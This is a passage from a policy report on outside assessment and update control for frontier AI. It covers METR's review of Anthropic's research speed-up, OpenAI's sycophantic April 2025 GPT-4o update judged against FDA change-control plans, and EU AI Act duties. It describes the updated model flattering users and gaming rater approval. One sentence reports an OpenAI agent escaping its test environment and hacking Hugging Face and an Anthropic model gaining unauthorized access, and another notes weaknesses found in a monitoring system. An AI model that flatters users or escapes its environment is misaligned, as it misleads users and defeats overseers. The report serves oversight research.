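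The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what made Anthropic's research faster could help a competitor do the same. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. But readers are left with a benchmark analysis that allows almost any answer from no speed-up to a tripling, and METR's assurance that the rest of the evidence supports a speed-up of about two times. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

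Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks METR is implying that its case is stronger with the redacted evidence than without it. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

Later assessments may show more. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's, including company laptops and desks. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto publication and may demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction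 is justified. How much METR can publish will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

### The August risk report

Anthropic had published its own account of the speed-up in August, in a 186-page report on the risks of its models. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version, which Brinsa reports was less definite. The central estimate in that version was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

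METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was literally consistent with this estimate, but readers would hardly have guessed how close the number was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's headline finding is weaker evidence against the August report than it may look, because the two figures use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), whereas METR compared the current pace with an earlier one. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the old pace without that extra help, so the help multiplied its speed by about 1.7. The 1.97 in Anthropic's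 private figures is a better reason to think that the public version understated the acceleration.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading the November assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

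McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. It therefore did not concede that it should have declared the threshold met in August.

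### The company's own numbers

The FDA collected more than 250 indicators from software companies and could not easily compare them. METR assessed only one company, but that company's figures for the effect of AI ranged from about 2 to 12.

| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that contributors merged per day, spring 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | More code is not the same as more research |
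| Employees' estimates of their own speed, October 2026 | About 12 times faster | Informal polls, in which staff voted with emoji |
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 times | The public version left out the underlying figures |
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Many of the benchmarks are becoming too easy |

These numbers are consistent with one another. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run and then learn nothing useful from it. But a company could quote the first two numbers to look fast or the others to look safe.

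Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how the eightfold increase in code affected research. Standard economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and the assumption is doubtful because AI can easily write more lines than a task needs.

METR had already found problems with Anthropic's internal measures in the spring. In its February report, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, citing a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence,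 including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research.

By then the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was in public use. Nobody outside a company can report what an unreleased model has done, so an assessor who can't test such a model has much less evidence to check the company's account against. Anthropic's tests are also becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the August report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because models now did too well on its best task-based tests for the scores to show further progress.

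### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor also needs employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

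The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company that admits an assessor still has secrets to protect, and someone whose job is to talk to METR could pass on something they shouldn't. OpenAI had itself worked with METR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has since patched the ones that affected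 its working systems.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees elsewhere may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Clear written rules would help both sides. Under the October terms, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, but the company can change that policy.

### Who may act as an assessor

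METR has no license to assess AI developers and doesn't need one. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that it works in a shared research center that also hosts staff from some AI companies, and that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these METR employees. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

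Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. The assessment weakens the first charge somewhat, since METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company. METR also doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, having announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August. The charge about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic decided what METR could examine and how much of it METR could publish. METR acknowledged that criticizing the redactions might reduce its future access to companies.

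Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Nobody outside could repeat METR's full analysis, because the necessary data are secret.

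On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

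There is a case for not requiring assessors to be licensed yet, because few organizations can assess a frontier developer and a licensing office would have to write standards for work that METR is still learning to do. But if assessors don't need licenses, a developer could choose a friendly one and nobody could disqualify it. The FRONTIER Act would address this for the largest developers through revocable licenses for assessors.

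One form of accreditation already exists under ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard that sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' systems for managing AI. Such a certificate covers a company's procedures, as an ISO 13485 certificate does for a device maker, and doesn't show that the certifier can judge how capable or dangerous a model is.

### The two kinds of assessment compared

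| | FDA appraisals | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary, with visits of a few days | Voluntary, over eleven weeks, with requests that Anthropic could refuse |
| Criteria | None fixed for the first appraisals | A defined question, but no pass mark |
| Measures | Each company chose its own | One index applied to successive models, plus internal data |
| Confidentiality | The FDA planned to keep companies' KPIs private | METR published its conclusions, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence |
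| Independence | A government agency | A nonprofit that needs the company's permission |
| Result of a bad finding | No precertification, so ordinary review would continue | Nothing automatic |

METR had the advantage of asking one question about something it could measure, using scores for the models themselves. The FDA's appraisers had to judge a whole organization without data linking their findings to how its products performed. But a faster pace of improvement is weak evidence of whether a particular model is safe, so neither METR's result nor an appraisal could have justified skipping that model's tests.

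Even if the FDA had kept a company's KPIs from the public, a government agency with power over the company's products would have seen them, whereas METR has no such power. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would show the unredacted evidence to people who could act on it.

If a company failed an FDA appraisal, ordinary product review would still have protected the public, but frontier models have no such safeguard. If METR finds that a developer has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, the developer decides whether it agrees with the finding and what to do about it.

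The state laws could change that a little, because they hold large developers to their own safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to use stronger safeguards above a certain rate of progress, an outside finding that it had reached that rate could help the state show that the company had broken its promise. But neither state requires an outside audit, so the company could avoid creating that evidence by not inviting an assessor.

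## Controlling updates to a general-purpose model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. The company published two accounts of the failure, describing how it decided to release an ordinary update to a widely used model. The case is therefore a good test of whether the FDA's change control plans could work for a general-purpose model.

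### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. To make an update, staff train the existing model further. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them and evaluate the result.

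According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

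The updated model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behavior usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in its human raters, so that its answers look preferable without being better.

Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- **Standard test sets**, which covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, generally gave good results.
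- **Safety tests** looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also covered questions about topics like suicide and health.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off.

The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. Despite a few experts' unease, OpenAI released the update because the quantitative results were good.

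The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A more flattering model could therefore do better in both the training and the trial.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system instructions to quickly reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

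In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. The second account, published on May 2, dealt with the release process. OpenAI promised to:

- formally approve the model's behavior before each launch, and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block it
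- block a launch on the strength of indirect measures or testers' impressions, even if user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- sometimes let volunteers try a new version first
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The changes it promised are sensible, but they are commitments about its own decisions, and it can still overrule a tester who has doubts.

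### The update under a change control plan

If OpenAI had needed an authorized plan for GPT-4o with the three parts the FDA requires, it would have had to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their impact.

OpenAI could have written a plan in advance that listed the update's components, such as retraining on more recent data or adding a reward signal based on users' ratings. But the FDA also wants to know what performance each change should achieve. In its first account of the update, OpenAI said it aimed to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks". No test could establish whether an update had done that, so an FDA reviewer would probably have rejected the description as too vague.

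A protocol could have caught the problem if it had included the right acceptance criterion. For example, it might test both versions in 1,000 conversations where someone proposes something unwise, such as giving up a prescribed drug without asking a doctor. If the old version endorses the plan in 50 conversations and the update in 120, the true increase is probably between 4.6 and 9.4 percentage points. The update would clearly fail if the protocol allowed an increase of at most two points.

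The need for such a test was foreseeable, because OpenAI already knew about sycophancy and discouraged it in writing. A reviewer who compared the company's description of good behavior with its list of tests could have noticed that the test was missing. But the update would have passed a protocol that contained only the tests OpenAI actually used. Such a protocol might even have strengthened the case for release, because the company could have said that the update met every agreed criterion.

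A plan can also specify what to do when the evidence conflicts. González and colleagues recommend that makers of medical AI define how they will weigh different measures, and how they will proceed if a new version is better overall but worse in some situations. OpenAI could have made its expert testers' impressions an acceptance criterion by deciding before testing that doubts from, say, three of them would stop a release until someone had investigated those doubts.

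In the impact assessment, a maker has to consider its changes together. This was important for the April 2025 update, since OpenAI thought the combination of changes caused the harm. Under the FDA's system, the company would have written the assessment and the agency's reviewers would have judged it before authorizing the plan. Instead, only OpenAI judged the update's impact. An outside reviewer might have asked what would happen if the model learned from people's approval while also remembering what they liked. But the reviewer would have had to ask this about a plan, before anyone had seen how the finished model behaved.

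### How the EU treats changes to a model

According to González and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act includes something like a change control plan for high-risk systems, such as medical software. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028.

General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, which relies on continuing duties rather than approval. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do serious damage on a large scale, such as to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models lists the main duties. The provider, the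 company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

Applying these duties to updates requires deciding when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its large initial training run, whatever the provider later does to it, before or after release. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o would therefore have been the same model as the version before it.

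This avoids much of the argument over whether an update creates a new product, and the provider's duties continue through every version. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Under the same approach, a company that keeps updating an old model could presumably argue that each version still has the later deadline.

The guidelines don't specify which updates need new tests. Companies can turn to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) for that. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's mandatory duties. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter far stricter than current industry practice.

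Under the Code, a company writes a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation.

| What happens | What the company does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that materially alters its abilities, tendencies or access to tools | Repeats the full risk assessment and updates the report | Before releasing the change |
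| People start using the model in materially different ways | Same | Within a reasonable time |
| The model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss | Same | Within a reasonable time |
| New evidence or better tests suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong | Same | Within a reasonable time |
| Six months pass, and the model is among the company's most capable | Sends an updated report, with some exceptions | At least every six months |

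The company does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. It sends the updated report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of confirming it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and take up to 15 business days for the full one. The Code does not require the company to wait for the office's approval before releasing the update.

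The Code did not exist when OpenAI released the April update, but it probably would not have stopped the release. Further training had changed the model's tendencies, which is one of the Code's examples of a change that can undermine an earlier assessment. But OpenAI expected a subtle change, and its tests hadn't measured the tendency that changed most, so it would have had little reason to think that the update undermined an earlier assessment. It could also have argued that flattery was not a systemic risk, though this argument would have been weaker for a product with 500 million weekly users, some of whom relied on it for personal advice.

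A company may therefore be unable to tell whether an update needs testing without testing it. The Code partly solves this by requiring quicker, often automated tests at set points throughout a model's life. If those tests turn up a possible problem, the company examines the model more closely. In April 2025, a short automated test for sycophancy might have been enough to prompt a closer look.

### When someone else changes the model

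Other companies modify general-purpose models, usually by training them further on their own data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

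If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and a software company uses 3 × 10^23 to adapt it for legal work, the developer remains the only provider, because the adaptation took just 1 percent of the original computing. The software company would have to use more than 10^25 operations, a third of the original amount, to become a provider. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

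The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach this threshold. That spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the computing power used to train it originally. The guidelines call the one-third test only "indicative" and require a judgment in each case, so a smaller modification could still be treated as significant. They are also not binding, and the EU's highest court could interpret the Act differently.

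### What the Commission can demand

The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Since then, according to 高, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information.

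The FDA had nothing comparable during the Pre-Cert pilot, at least where companies' processes were concerned.

| | FDA in the pilot | European Commission since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Nine volunteers | Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Information | Could not require more than existing law demanded | Can demand documents |
| Testing | Relied on evidence that companies supplied | Can evaluate models itself |
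| Response to bad findings | Ordinary powers over devices | Corrective measures, limits on sales, and fines |
| Release of a product | Needed the usual clearance or approval | No approval needed under the Code |

The FDA could keep an unreviewed product off the market but could not make companies report comparable measures. The Commission is in roughly the opposite position. For instance, it could ask all large developers how they test updates for sycophancy and compare their answers, which would overcome one of the pilot's main difficulties. But it would probably learn about a bad update at the same time as the public, or later.

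The AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three other organizations. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. By December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI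 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, but under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins with its initial training. The Commission's resolution of this will also matter for updates, because companies test new versions before releasing them, and a capable version can do damage during testing.

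The Commission also has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size could examine a few important updates in depth but could not check every update from every developer, so it has to rely mainly on the companies to recognize which changes matter.

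### Who decides that a change is large enough

A device maker decides whether a software change needs a new FDA submission, and the developer of a general-purpose model has similar discretion. California, for example, requires a public report on a "substantially modified" frontier model, but the developer first judges whether a modification is substantial. Under the EU's Code, a company chooses when to run the quicker tests. It could run them every three months, after a certain amount of further training, or whenever it gives the model new tools. It has to justify its choice in a safety framework that the AI Office can read in full.

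The Code sets a standard for who should make these decisions inside a company. A company meets it if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk management and a senior executive monitors it. That executive must not also run research or product development. This arrangement would have been useful in April 2025, when the people who wanted to release a popular update were also the ones weighing a few testers' doubts about it. But the Code doesn't give the executive a veto.

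Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own safety policies, which they revise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the versions current that November, which were Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, all dated April 2025 or later. A developer can therefore change both the model and the rule that triggers new tests of it. The Code at least requires a company to record how and why it changed its framework, with a version number and a date.

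OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o failure shows how such a trigger works. At that time, the company checked whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons only if the model was "potentially frontier". It had people attack a model to find weaknesses if the model was at the frontier or had risky new features. A change of personality in an existing model would probably have met neither condition. These triggers were reasonable for the dangers they addressed, but they did not cover updates that changed how a model treated people without making it more capable.

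A written threshold still leaves a company room for judgment, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over AI-accelerated research showed. A threshold for retesting could lead to similar disagreements, because a developer that wants to release an update has a reason to conclude that the change is small.

### What carries over from medical devices

Several parts of a change control plan don't depend on what the product is for. A developer can set acceptance criteria for an update before testing it, whether the model interprets X-rays or holds conversations. The main difficulty is choosing what to measure, but a developer can add a criterion after each failure, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. The developer can also compare each version with an older, acceptable one, as the FDA recommends for devices.

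Keeping records of each version would also work for general-purpose models, though the records would have to cover more. González and colleagues write that any output of a medical AI system should be reproducible from its input and version. For a chatbot, the version would have to include the system instructions, safeguards and connected tools along with the weights. OpenAI has changed GPT-4o's behavior by rewriting only its instructions. A full record would also include the user's stored memories and the random choices the model made, but keeping all of that for every conversation would be expensive and bad for privacy. For most purposes, it would be enough to know which version each user had and when.

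A staged release limits how many people a bad update reaches, but only if each stage lasts long enough. OpenAI went from the first users to everyone in about a day, and needed two more days to recognize the problem. If it had paused at 5 percent of users until Monday, most people would never have received the flattering version. The company would also have needed to check something other than user ratings, because the earlier trial had shown that users liked the update.

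Restoring the old version worked well because OpenAI still had it and ran the model on its own servers, so it could switch everyone back in about a day. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, since people keep the copies they have downloaded. Such a developer would need stricter tests before release. Even when a company can restore an old version, doing so only prevents further harm. It wouldn't help someone who had already stopped taking a prescribed drug because of the chatbot.

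### A product with no fixed use

An FDA plan covers changes within a device's intended use, but general-purpose models have no intended use. People can also start using a model for new purposes without any update. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A plan written in 2024 might have omitted tests for this use because the use did not yet seem important.

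The best reply is to confine a plan to one use. A developer could, for example, offer a separate version of its model for customer service, with a list of permitted changes and tests based on real customers' questions. This would work much like a plan for a medical device and give companies that build on the model a stable version to rely on. But if other users get the same weights, an update that passes the customer service tests might make the model worse at discussing grief. The developer would have to keep separate versions or test the update for every important use.

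Alternatively, a plan could specify the harms to avoid instead of the uses to allow. For example, it could bar any update that raises the model's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge above a certain level, whatever people use the model for. The EU's Code is somewhat similar, since it organizes its assessments around systemic risks. This approach suits a few severe dangers that experts have already identified. It would have been less likely to help with GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI did not block releases for that kind of danger.

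### Changes that nobody has listed

Frontier developers often can't list the specific changes that the FDA expects in a plan. They combine many adjustments in one update, and a training method they will want to use in six months may not exist yet.

A plan could instead cover one class of change. It might allow a developer to correct the system instructions, tighten a safety filter or retrain the model on more recent data, as long as the reward signals stay the same. Any other change would need a full assessment. The April update would have fallen outside such a plan because it introduced a new reward signal. OpenAI would then have had to assess the whole update, but it might still have missed the sycophancy if the assessment didn't test for it.

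The benefit of such a plan depends on how many updates it covers. It will save the developer little work if almost every update contains something new. The developer could release routine and experimental changes at different times, which would also make it easier to find the cause of a problem. However, this would delay the experimental changes, which developers may consider the most valuable.

Plans would also expire quickly. The FDA treats an authorized plan as a characteristic of the device it was authorized with, so a maker can't simply transfer it to another product. If regulators followed the EU's definition of a model, a plan could last until the developer replaced the model with one from a new initial training run. Parts of the old plan, such as its tests, might carry over, but a more capable successor could have abilities they don't cover.

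### Users nobody can sample

A device maker tests an update on cases that represent its patients. If its software finds 90 percent of the tumors in a well-chosen sample, it should do about as well among similar patients elsewhere. But OpenAI had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", and no fixed set of test questions could represent them all. Some users also look for ways to make a model misbehave, whereas lung nodules don't change in response to the software that detects them.

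Rare failures matter when a model has many users. Suppose an updated model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. If 500 million people each have one conversation in a week, about 5,000 of them will receive dangerous advice.

A developer could respond by testing the model for particular groups, such as teenagers or people in a mental health crisis, and setting a separate limit for each. The FDA asks device makers to do something similar for high-risk patients. The developer could also draw test cases from a random sample of recent conversations, with users' consent, and replace them as habits change. This sample would represent current users fairly well, but it would not show how a new group would use the model or what weaknesses a determined attacker might find. For those cases, the developer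 would have to rely on monitoring the model after release and being able to restore the old version quickly.
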